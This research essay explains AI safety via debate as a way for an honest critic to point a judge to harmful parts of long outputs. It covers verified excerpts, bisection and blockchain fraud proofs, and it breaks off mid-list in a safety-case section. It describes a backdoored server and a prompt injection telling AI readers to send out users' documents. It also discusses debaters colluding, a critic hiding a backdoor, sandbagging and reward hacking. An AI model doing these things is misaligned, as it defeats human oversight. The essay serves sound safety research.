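# How honest AI debaters can point judges to harmful sections of long outputs

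## Judging an output too long to read

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue against each other in a zero-sum game, and a judge decides which one wins. The judge can be a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters, and usually decides without reading all of the disputed work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a method of training AI systems in *AI safety via debate*. Debate also suits the narrower task of exposing harm in long AI-written work before anyone uses it.

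The output might be a program, a plan or a document. A harmful section is a part that would cause damage if somebody used the output, whether an author planted the harm or it got in by accident. The defender is the debater that produced the output or argues that it is safe. The critic examines the output and may claim that it contains harm. Either debater can support a point by showing the judge an excerpt, a short piece of the output copied exactly.

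### Why the judge cannot read everything

Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. An AI model's output from a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post from Google DeepMind. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so one million tokens of prose would take more than 52 hours to read without pausing.

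AI-written software can be too long for a person to read in full. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 AI agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents generated 140 million tokens and produced 100,000 lines of code. Carlini, who used to test companies' products by breaking into them, worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. He warns that it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done.

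*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who found agent-written code difficult to review. Their shortcuts included treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, although a test covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Heavy review workloads add pressure to take such shortcuts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of code changes per engineer with the help of AI. The number of changes per engineer doubled, but so did the load on each reviewer, and within months automated review covered more of the code than human review did.

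Regulators rely on human readers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to detect and address anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that such rules assume reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. When the volume consistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, their approval becomes a formality.

Length is only one reason a long output is hard to judge. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. The finished paper could show no sign of a problem. The fault lies in one choice among many, and even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly.

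Computers can check some mathematical proofs that are too long to read. Levent Alpöge's 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, runs to roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language whose checker tests every logical step, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Nobody has to read either proof, because a valid step has an exact definition that a small program can apply. Some properties of software also have such definitions, but "harmful" in general does not. Even a formal check doesn't establish that the thing checked is the thing people care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code accompanying OpenAI's solution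 to the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the paper.

For everything else, developers increasingly hand the judging to another AI model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call fast human judgement of very long task attempts hopelessly impractical. They expect each generation of models to supply the verdicts that train the next, while people design the rules and audit the results. The judge is then weaker than the system it judges, and that system tends to learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the post. When they rewarded a model according to a smaller model's verdicts, the verdicts grew steadily more favourable, while the answers improved early on and then got worse. With a critic attacking each solution before the verdict, accuracy peaked at 74.7%,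 against 72.6% without one, and then held up much better. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The judge saw each solution whole, so these experiments address the judge's weakness but not the problem of outputs too long to read.

People and weaker models may also respond differently to the same debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate improved human participants' judgements, but the effect on weaker models' accuracy ranged from significant gains to losses.

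### The debate game

The 2018 proposal starts from a limit on learning from human feedback. People can rate work that they could not have done themselves, such as a robot's backflip, but only while they can still tell good work from bad. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect that ability to fail as AI systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. The remedy is to have a second, equally capable system point out the flaws. Since the second system may be wrong or dishonest, the first gets to answer. The game of Irving and colleagues has five steps:

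1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to favour whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The method then depends on one central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The three researchers treat whether this holds in a given setting as a question for experiment. If it does, they hope the game settles into an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can, meaning that neither could do better by changing its strategy alone.

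Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or any other destination. A full justification of the answer would be a tree of all possible arguments and replies, far too large to show anyone, but a debate follows a single path through it. If both agents choose their moves well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short post published alongside the paper, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury.

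Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, gives the idea a precise form. Let H stand for the judge, treated as a fast procedure that returns yes or no. A judge working alone on a question q computes H(q). With one debater to supply evidence x, the judge can settle any question of the form "there exists an x such that H(q, x) is yes". The evidence x is a witness: it lets the judge confirm a claim that it could not have worked out alone. Adding an opponent gives

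∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which reads "there is a piece of evidence x that survives every possible reply y". Further rounds add further layers. With a number of rounds that grows moderately with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains all problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly and real judges are not fixed procedures.

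Under the formula, a critic can support the claim that an output contains a harmful section with a single excerpt, but no excerpt can establish that the output is safe, because that is a claim about every part of it. A judge who has not read the rest can believe the output is safe only because a capable critic with every reason to find harm found none.

### Answers too big to show

In the simple game, the answers are about a sentence long. Irving and colleagues noted that many useful answers would be longer, such as a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds. They proposed that the agents still choose their full answers at the start, then reveal small parts of either answer as they argue. Suppose Bob, a system with bad aims, writes an answer that would have bad consequences if anyone followed it. Alice can warn the judge of the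 danger while most of the answer stays hidden. The judge doesn't have to read the full text, and presumably can't be misled by the parts that stay hidden.

The proposal, which is one short paragraph long, requires that debaters be unable to lie about the parts of the output they reveal. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever uncovers the coin. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the rules for how a debater names a place in the output and shows what is really there.

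The same paper includes a small experiment in which debaters reveal parts of an image to a judge. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two agents saw the whole image, each announced a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge chose the true digit over the false one 88.9% of the time, even though the dishonest agent had picked half the pixels. Identifying a digit is far simpler than judging a codebase, but the arrangement carries over, in that the judge sees very little and the debaters choose what it sees but cannot fake it.

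*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later put a limit on how much the judge needs to read in a debate about a computation made up of many elementary steps, called gates. One debater writes down the result of every gate. The other either accepts them all or points to one gate whose result does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which gate it is, its claimed result and its two inputs, and checks only that gate. For a computation with s gates, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of reading, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability. It also relies on a table of rules to decide whether a gate is wrong, and a judge reading an excerpt from a plan or a program has no such table.

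### Three running examples

Three invented cases show what a critic and a judge would actually have to do.

The first is a 40,000-line program that runs a company's file server. Twelve of the lines, or 0.03%, form a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose, called the trigger. Here the trigger is a particular user name, and anyone who enters it gets in without a password. The program otherwise works as it should. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to cover it all.

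The second is a laboratory plan with 200 steps for making a new adhesive. In one step, the technician pours two waste liquids into the same container, where they react and give off a toxic gas. At fifty words a step, a judge could read the plan in about 42 minutes. Reading it would not help much, because the judge is not a chemist and the dangerous step looks like routine cleanup. The plan is too long to check because the judge would have to consult a textbook or an expert about each step.

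The third is a 300-page technical report from a supplier. An appendix contains a one-sentence instruction for any AI model processing the file to send the user's other documents to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, text that an AI model may obey as if its user had written it. At 400 words a page, a person would need nearly eight and a half hours to read the report, and might still skim the appendix.

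Debate looks promising here because in each case the harmful section would fit on one screen. Four things must go right before the judge acts on it. The critic must look for harm, which depends on its incentives, and must find the harmful section among thousands of harmless ones. It must then show the judge that section accurately, with its correct location and enough context to make sense. Finally, the judge must recognise the harm when shown the section with an explanation. This last condition is the recognition assumption.

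These are links in a chain, so their chances multiply:

P(harm exposed) = P(critic looks) × P(finds it, having looked) × P(shows it truthfully, having found it) × P(judge recognises it, having seen it).

If each of the four links held nine times in ten, the debate would expose about 66% of harmful sections. If the first three held that often but the judge recognised harm only one time in ten, it would expose only about 7%.

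## Committing to a location and showing a true excerpt

The third link in that chain, showing the harmful section truthfully, depends mostly on the rules of the debate. Even after the critic has found the harm, it has to direct a judge who has seen almost none of the output to one place, and the judge has to be sure that the text shown really appears there in the output.

### The moves in order

The 2018 proposal and the experiments that followed it suggest a procedure like this one, applied here to the file server with the backdoor:

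1. The defender hands over the program, and software stores a copy that nobody can change.
2. The critic names a place and gives a reason: lines 31,204 to 31,215 let in anyone who enters a certain user name, without asking for a password.
3. The software copies those twelve lines from the stored program and shows them to the judge.
4. The defender replies. It might argue that the critic has misread the lines, or reveal more of the program, such as a comment stating that they run only during testing.
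5. The critic answers. It might reveal the build instruction that puts the same lines into the finished product.
6. The exchange continues until one debater has no answer, or until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

Each reply should narrow the dispute. If the defender says the lines are for testing, it no longer disputes what they do, only whether they run in the finished product. The judge can settle that by reading one more line, and will then have read perhaps twenty lines out of 40,000.

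The critic also has to stick to its accusation. In the vacation example of Irving and colleagues, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A critic that drops lines 31,204 to 31,215 and starts on another part of the program should lose for the same reason. Otherwise the judge would have to follow the critic from one suspicion to the next through the whole program, and the debate would save no reading.

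### Making the excerpt impossible to fake

If debaters could make up excerpts, a critic could invent a backdoor, and a defender could hide a real one by showing clean code in its place. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) warn in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that their results depend on verified evidence. Their judge could not see the stories being debated, so without verification, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story and the judge could not have checked it.

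Debaters marked each quotation, and software searched the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only the verified ones. AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations anyway. When the researchers removed quotations and left only arguments, the AI judge's accuracy fell because lying became easier. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only show quotations. The researchers kept the arguments because people find that format more natural to read. A judge looking at unfamiliar code would also need arguments to learn why the quoted lines matter.

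Ignoring punctuation does little damage when checking an excerpt from a short story, but it would be unsafe for software. In many programming languages, a single exclamation mark turns "if the password is correct" into "if the password is not correct", so a checker for code has to compare every character. It also has to report where the excerpt comes from, because a match proves only that the words occur somewhere in the output.

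If the judge doesn't trust whoever stores the output, a cryptographic hash recorded in advance can show whether the text has changed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. A Merkle tree extends this to parts of a file. It hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until a single fingerprint remains. To prove that a line sits at a given position in a 40,000-line program, a debater needs to supply only the line and 16 hashes.

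### Reading experiments with a hidden passage

Two studies tested verified quotations with AI models that are now long outdated. In the first, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they could not read, which averaged 27,700 characters. Two debaters who could read the stories argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations, which were highlighted for the judge. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, losing a few points for every extra round. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team.

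The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and had twice the space per turn. Khan and colleagues used a similar design with AI debaters, three rounds and a limit of 150 words per argument. Before each turn, their software generated 16 arguments and used the one an AI model rated most persuasive.

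| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by an AI model (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The judges needed very little of the text, with human debates revealing 3.5% of the story on average and consultancies 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can believe a debater's claim without seeing proof if the opponent had the chance to refute it and didn't. Irving and colleagues had seen something similar in an informal game in which two people, Alice and Bob, argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal only one pixel per game. If Alice lied about the colour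 of a pixel, Bob could reveal it and win, so when he left it hidden he was in effect admitting that she had told the truth. Debaters can therefore have a reason to stay honest even when nobody shows an excerpt, because an opponent could use one to expose a lie.

Verification doesn't help if the honest debater shows the wrong passage. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In the later study, poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the human judges' errors in debates. GPT-4 was especially weak at this in 2023, when it quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did. This may explain why debate between copies of GPT-4 did no better than consultancy.

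These judges also had the advantage of knowing that exactly one of the two answers was right. The judge of a long output, such as a 40,000-line program, lacks this advantage because nobody can tell them for certain whether the program contains a backdoor.

### True quotations that mislead

An exact quotation can still give a false impression. Michael and colleagues published transcripts about a story called "The Cool War", in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans, which was the right answer, or wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

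In the consultancy, the expert argued for the wrong answer and supported it with a strong quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge suspected that the expert was hiding something and asked for contrary evidence and for the first and last lines of the story. After eleven turns, the judge still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence.

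In the debate on the same question, the dishonest debater used the same quotation, and after the opening statements the judge put 70% on the wrong answer. The honest debater then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The honest debater, who had already quoted the report of the Cubans' arrest, pointed out that all this happens after the sale. The judge finished with 99% on the right answer.

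The researchers picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so the transcripts illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it works. The error counts are better evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, so the judge doesn't have to guess what to ask for.

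A critic reviewing code might accurately quote a line that deletes every file in a folder. The defender can then reveal the line above it, which shows that the folder holds only temporary files. The critic can do the same when the defender quotes selectively. This works only if the judge waits for the reply. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, and after any change in the judge's preferred answer. Debaters also need enough space to show the missing context, though unlimited space would let them overwhelm the judge with text.

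### Naming the first mistake

Irving and colleagues describe a harder case, a mathematical proof thousands of pages long in a field that the judge has never studied. Alice says that it contains at least one mistake, and that the first is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma as a trivial consequence of Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debaters continue until they reach an inference simple enough to check. It might run like this:

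1. Any free functor is a left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. Therefore there is only one free functor.

These are terms from category theory, but a judge who has never heard of them can still see that the fourth statement follows from the other three. In the same way, if a town has exactly one mayor and every mayor has exactly one deputy, the town has exactly one deputy mayor. If Alice accepts the first three statements and rejects the fourth, she loses.

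When Alice called Lemma 23.8 the first mistake, she accepted everything before it, including Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. This removed more than 1,700 pages from the dispute. She can't now reject any of those earlier statements without contradicting her own accusation.

Under this rule, Bob wins if Alice is right that the proof is wrong but mistaken about where the error is. A win for the defender therefore shows only that this accusation failed. The three researchers also expected readers to feel uneasy about the example. They asked whether people are good at checking statements that contain words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a flawed step that the opponent fails to point out.

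The idea of a first mistake works for proofs because each step relies only on earlier ones. It carries over fairly well to the laboratory plan, because a critic that calls step 137 the first dangerous step concedes that the 136 before it are safe. A program does not run from its first line to its last, so the critic has to commit to something else, such as a place in the code, an input and what happens when somebody enters it. A critic can't make this kind of accusation about harm spread over many innocent-looking pieces.

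### What commitment added in the digit experiment

The 2018 digit-image experiment measured the value of committing in advance. The liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The test was strict because the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.

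They then stopped requiring the liar to commit to a digit. The judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The liar could start by making the image look like a 3 and switch to an 8 if the pixels ended up looking more like one. Accuracy, meaning how often the honest debater won, fell to 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six. With four pixels, debate was 37 percentage points more accurate than random pixels when the liar had to commit, but only 11.5 points more accurate when it didn't.

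Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving second. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. When the liar had to commit, the gap shrank from about 17 percentage points to about three.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let debaters reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. Long outputs raise the same difficulty because the harm may come from something missing, such as a password check. No short excerpt can show that a program never checks the password, but the critic can claim that it doesn't and leave the defender to reveal the check if there is one.

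### Halving a dispute

When debaters disagree about the result of a long calculation, they can use bisection to find the error by repeatedly cutting the disputed part in half. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to count the primes below 500 and the primes from 500 up separately. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in two, and they repeat the process.

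After about ten rounds, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 517 is prime. The judge checks it and finds that 517 is 11 times 47. The judge's only other task has been to confirm that each pair of counts adds up to the count it replaced.

Bisection takes about log₂(n) rounds to find the disputed step in a calculation of n steps, so a million steps take about 20 rounds and a billion take about 30. The gate-by-gate debate described earlier finds the step faster, but one debater first has to write down the result of every step. With bisection, Alice states only the intermediate results that Bob asks about.

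### Disputes with money at stake

Bisection already settles disputes on blockchains, which are records that many computers maintain together. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also run programs. Having every computer repeat every step takes a lot of computation, so systems called optimistic rollups do the work elsewhere and post only the result. The blockchain accepts the result unless somebody challenges it in time. In *Dave*, Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) trace the method for settling these challenges back to work by Canetti and colleagues on how a weak referee can find the honest party in a dispute over a long computation.

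*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear early version of this. One party posts a result with a deposit, and a challenger puts down its own deposit. The first party splits its claim into two, each part covering half of the steps, and the challenger chooses which part to dispute. They repeat this until they disagree about a single instruction. The first party must then supply a short proof, which the blockchain can check, that it carried out this instruction correctly. A party that misses a deadline loses. The winner gets its deposit back along with half of the loser's, and the rest goes to the computers that refereed the dispute.

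Deposits discourage both false results and baseless challenges. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes penalties for each, which protect the system from spam. Two dishonest participants could still cheat if one posted a false result and the other challenged it and lost on purpose. Kalodner and colleagues therefore discard any challenged result, even if its author wins, and make the author submit it again. In an AI debate, a critic could also lose on purpose, which would make a harmful output appear to have survived scrutiny.

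The disputes take few moves but can take a long time. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example in which each player makes 21 moves and has about a week on their clock, which runs only during their turn, as in chess. Players get a week because attackers may be able to keep an honest player's moves off the blockchain for a while. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that Ethereum's users widely believe the community would step in before such an attack lasted more than seven days.

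Attackers can exploit the long clocks. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker with N deposits could stall an earlier version of Arbitrum in which each party fought one challenge at a time. The attacker puts one deposit on a false result and the others on the correct result, under different names. The attacker then arranges for the false claimant to face these accomplices first, and each of them loses on purpose as slowly as the clock allows. The delay is about 2N challenge periods, so with one-week periods, ten deposits would cause a delay of roughly 20 weeks. Because of this attack, Arbitrum allowed only a small group of approved parties to take part.

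The accomplices had committed only to the final answer, so they could back the correct result and still lose by lying about the steps in between. BoLD, the replacement, uses a Merkle tree to make each party commit at the start to a record of every intermediate state. Only one answer then matches the record each time the dispute is halved, so a party that starts with the correct record can't lose by misstating it. Nehab and colleagues use a similar commitment and write that it exposes "lies instead of just liars". A defender in an AI debate could make a comparable commitment by stating in advance what each part of its program does. The critic could then name one statement that doesn't match the code.

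BoLD limits the delay no matter how many deposits an attacker makes. According to the documentation for Arbitrum, which now uses BoLD, the protocol resolves a dispute within seven days as long as an honest party takes part and can pay the costs. Those costs can be high. Shoup explains in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that BoLD keeps delays as short as possible, while Dave, the protocol of Nehab and colleagues, keeps costs low for the participants. Dave's designers estimate that a dispute takes two to five challenge periods.

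### An exact rule for every step

Rollup disputes are easier to settle than disputes about harm because both sides agree on the starting point and on a rule that determines exactly what each instruction does. If they reach different results, at least one of them is wrong, and the referee can find out which by checking a single instruction, without understanding what the program is for.

Some accusations against software can share this advantage. If the critic gives the user name that opens the file server, the judge can have somebody run the program and enter it. If the debaters disagree about why the server let the user in, they can repeatedly halve the record of that run until they reach the one instruction they disagree about. The defender may still claim that the company asked for the account for emergency maintenance, which the rules for executing instructions can't settle.

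Irving and colleagues point out that halving a simulation to find an error works only if each step has one correct result. When steps involve randomness, a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that each look plausible but are extremely unlikely together, leaving no single wrong step to find.

For the adhesive plan, the debaters could narrow the dispute from 200 steps to one, and then to whether two waste liquids give off a toxic gas when mixed. The judge can be certain that the plan tells the technician to mix them. To decide whether the mixture gives off the gas, the judge has to know some chemistry, look up the reaction, or choose which debater to believe.

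## Why the critic would report harm, and when it would stay silent

The rules for excerpts help the judge only if the critic makes an accusation. In debate, the critic's incentive to make one is its training reward.

### How exposing harm pays

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments at Google DeepMind, the judge votes eight times on each solution. The defender receives r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If the defender wins six votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The rewards always add up to one, so each debater can gain only what the other loses.

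Suppose the output is the file server with the backdoor, and the judge would give the defender seven of the eight votes if the critic stayed silent. The critic would then get 0.125. If it points to the twelve lines and the judge sees what they do, perhaps only one vote stays with the defender, and the critic gets 0.875. Reporting the backdoor therefore gains the critic 0.75. If the judge barely understands code and changes only one vote, reporting gains it just 0.125, so the critic has less reason to look for harm when the judge can't recognise it.

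The defender's rewards are the reverse of the critic's. It gets 0.125 if the critic exposes the backdoor and 0.875 if it writes a clean program that the judge accepts, so rewarding the critic for finding harm also gives the defender an incentive to leave harm out.

The reward discourages silence far more than it discourages false alarms, because the critic still receives 1 − r when the program is clean and so benefits from a false accusation if the judge believes it. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but both kinds ended up attacking in the same way. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later.

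A reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely, whether or not the critic wants it. When a company later runs a debate about a finished program, the critic reports harm only if training has made that its habit.

### What training has to get right

The debaters need to be about equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The simplest remedy is to have one model play both roles, as Kenton and colleagues did. The order of moves may still favor one side. Irving and colleagues suggest playing each debate twice with the roles swapped, or giving one side extra points, as Go players do.

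Training also has to bring the debaters close to equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near this point will sometimes overlook an argument but won't mislead the judge on purpose. They admit that the hope is "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training could go round in circles:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and learn to point out flaws along the way.
2. With no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them.
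3. One debater goes back to lying and wins for a while.

One remedy is to train each debater against a pool of opponents saved from earlier in training, some of which still lie. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against such a pool, but later versions succeeded without one.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching defenders against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both roles improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycling. But even the best defender got about a quarter of the mathematics problems wrong, so the critic always had real mistakes to find.

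Sabotage could be much rarer. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor and exposing it was worth 0.75, a critic that found every backdoor would gain only 0.00075 per program on average. A critic that stopped searching would lose almost nothing, and its skill could fade.

### Planting flaws for practice

Developers can keep the critic in practice by planting flaws in the outputs it examines. If they put a backdoor in one program in ten, the average gain from finding backdoors rises a hundredfold, to 0.075 per program.

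*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes using planted bugs to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also tried to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it and rank them accordingly.

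CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than experienced human reviewers. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse, even on naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. The programs were short, though, and the planted bugs differed from the mistakes AI models usually make.

Hiring people to plant bugs is slow, so other researchers have trained models to do it. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had one model alternate between breaking working programs and repairing them. It received the most reward for bugs it could repair on only some attempts. The bugs became harder but less realistic, and the model's ability to repair bugs written by people improved at first and then declined.

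The researchers then mixed in 900 bugs from people and other AI models and rewarded the model for planting similar ones. This raised the average repair rate by seven percentage points over ordinary self-play. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports that a model learned more when it kept planting new bugs than when it practised on old ones. However, the bugs it planted became superficial when its instructions were simple. Both projects trained a model to repair programs it knew were broken, whereas a critic first has to notice that something is wrong.

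Planted flaws also let developers test whether the critic stays silent about harm, because they know what it should have reported. But a capable critic might learn to report the planted flaws and ignore the real ones. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell whether somebody had tampered with a program. Small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with size, so a strong critic may be able to tell planted flaws from real ones.

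### When both debaters want the harm to survive

Collusion is a more serious problem than a lack of practice. Suppose the defender and critic are copies of one misaligned model, whose goals conflict with its developers', and it wants the backdoor to reach the company's server. The defender writes the backdoor, and the critic recognises it but says nothing. They don't need to communicate, because each can predict what a copy of itself would do. The critic gives up 0.75 in reward by staying silent, but that won't deter it if it cares more about the backdoor.

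Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debater with two aims using the formula

U = Φ + λΨ,

where Φ is how well it does in the debate, Ψ is how well it achieves a hidden aim, and λ is how much weight it gives to that aim. They show mathematically that a debater can slant its claims too slightly to affect its chance of winning and still pass hidden information to the judge. The total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

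A critic that can choose among true claims could use that choice to hide harm. If the file server also has an ordinary bug, the critic can report that bug, win the debate and never mention the backdoor. It may then lose no reward, and the judge has no reason to suspect that it held anything back.

Rewarding both debaters when both appear honest would make matters worse. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody has an independent definition of honesty, so the debaters could collude on lies that agree with each other. Under a zero-sum reward, at least one of them always has an incentive to stop colluding.

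In a 2026 Google DeepMind post on debate training, Kenton and colleagues argue that debate should begin before models would collude. They accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. If developers already suspect that their models are somewhat misaligned, the models "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". They therefore propose starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and using training that discourages collusion. Developers could later run full debates on some of the finished model's work to catch bad behaviour.

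This plan assumes that developers can tell whether a model is still honest enough. A model might protect a bad habit through exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding behaviour that training would reward. If a critic never reports a certain kind of backdoor, even by chance, training has no successful report to reinforce.

Experiments posted in 2026 by Brown, Kirch and colleagues suggest that training can correct this kind of silence, but slowly. They taught a small critic to accept false claims about health, using only questions that it could answer correctly itself. This cut the share of health lies it caught from 56% to 8%. They then trained it with a judge that always penalised it for accepting a lie. After 6,380 steps it caught 74% and was still improving, while a critic that had never been taught to accept false health claims had levelled off near 90%. The gap was larger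 when the judge let more of the lies pass.

In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues started with debaters that answered every question wrongly. They told the debaters to keep underperforming on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training questions, and to answer normally on everything else. Accuracy recovered much more slowly on health than on other topics. The better explanation was that progress on other topics had stopped carrying over to health, rather than that the debaters were colluding, as the researchers first suspected. The debaters agreed with each other less often on health than elsewhere, and when half of the training questions were about health, they improved equally fast on health and other topics.

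If critics behave in the same way, practice on ordinary bugs may do little to make a critic report backdoors that it has a reason to ignore. Developers would then have to plant many examples of the kinds of harm they fear most. Kenton and colleagues found that defenders instructed to give wrong answers soon learned to give right ones, but they call this a relatively mild test. An instruction is probably easier to train away than a goal the model has acquired on its own.

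If Anyone Builds It raises a broader objection in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, arguing that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude. It compares them to a city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. The children reward anyone who informs on a plot, but this stops working once the sociopaths can take the treasure chest that pays for the rewards. This is a good reason to doubt that debate could restrain AIs able to seize control of their own rewards. It applies less to training weaker models, which have to earn their rewards from the judge.

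### The case for trusting a research agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for a model trained by debate. In their scenario, an AI company gives a research agent a question and lets it work in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The main worry is sabotage, such as faked data or bugs in the research code.

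The argument has four parts:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
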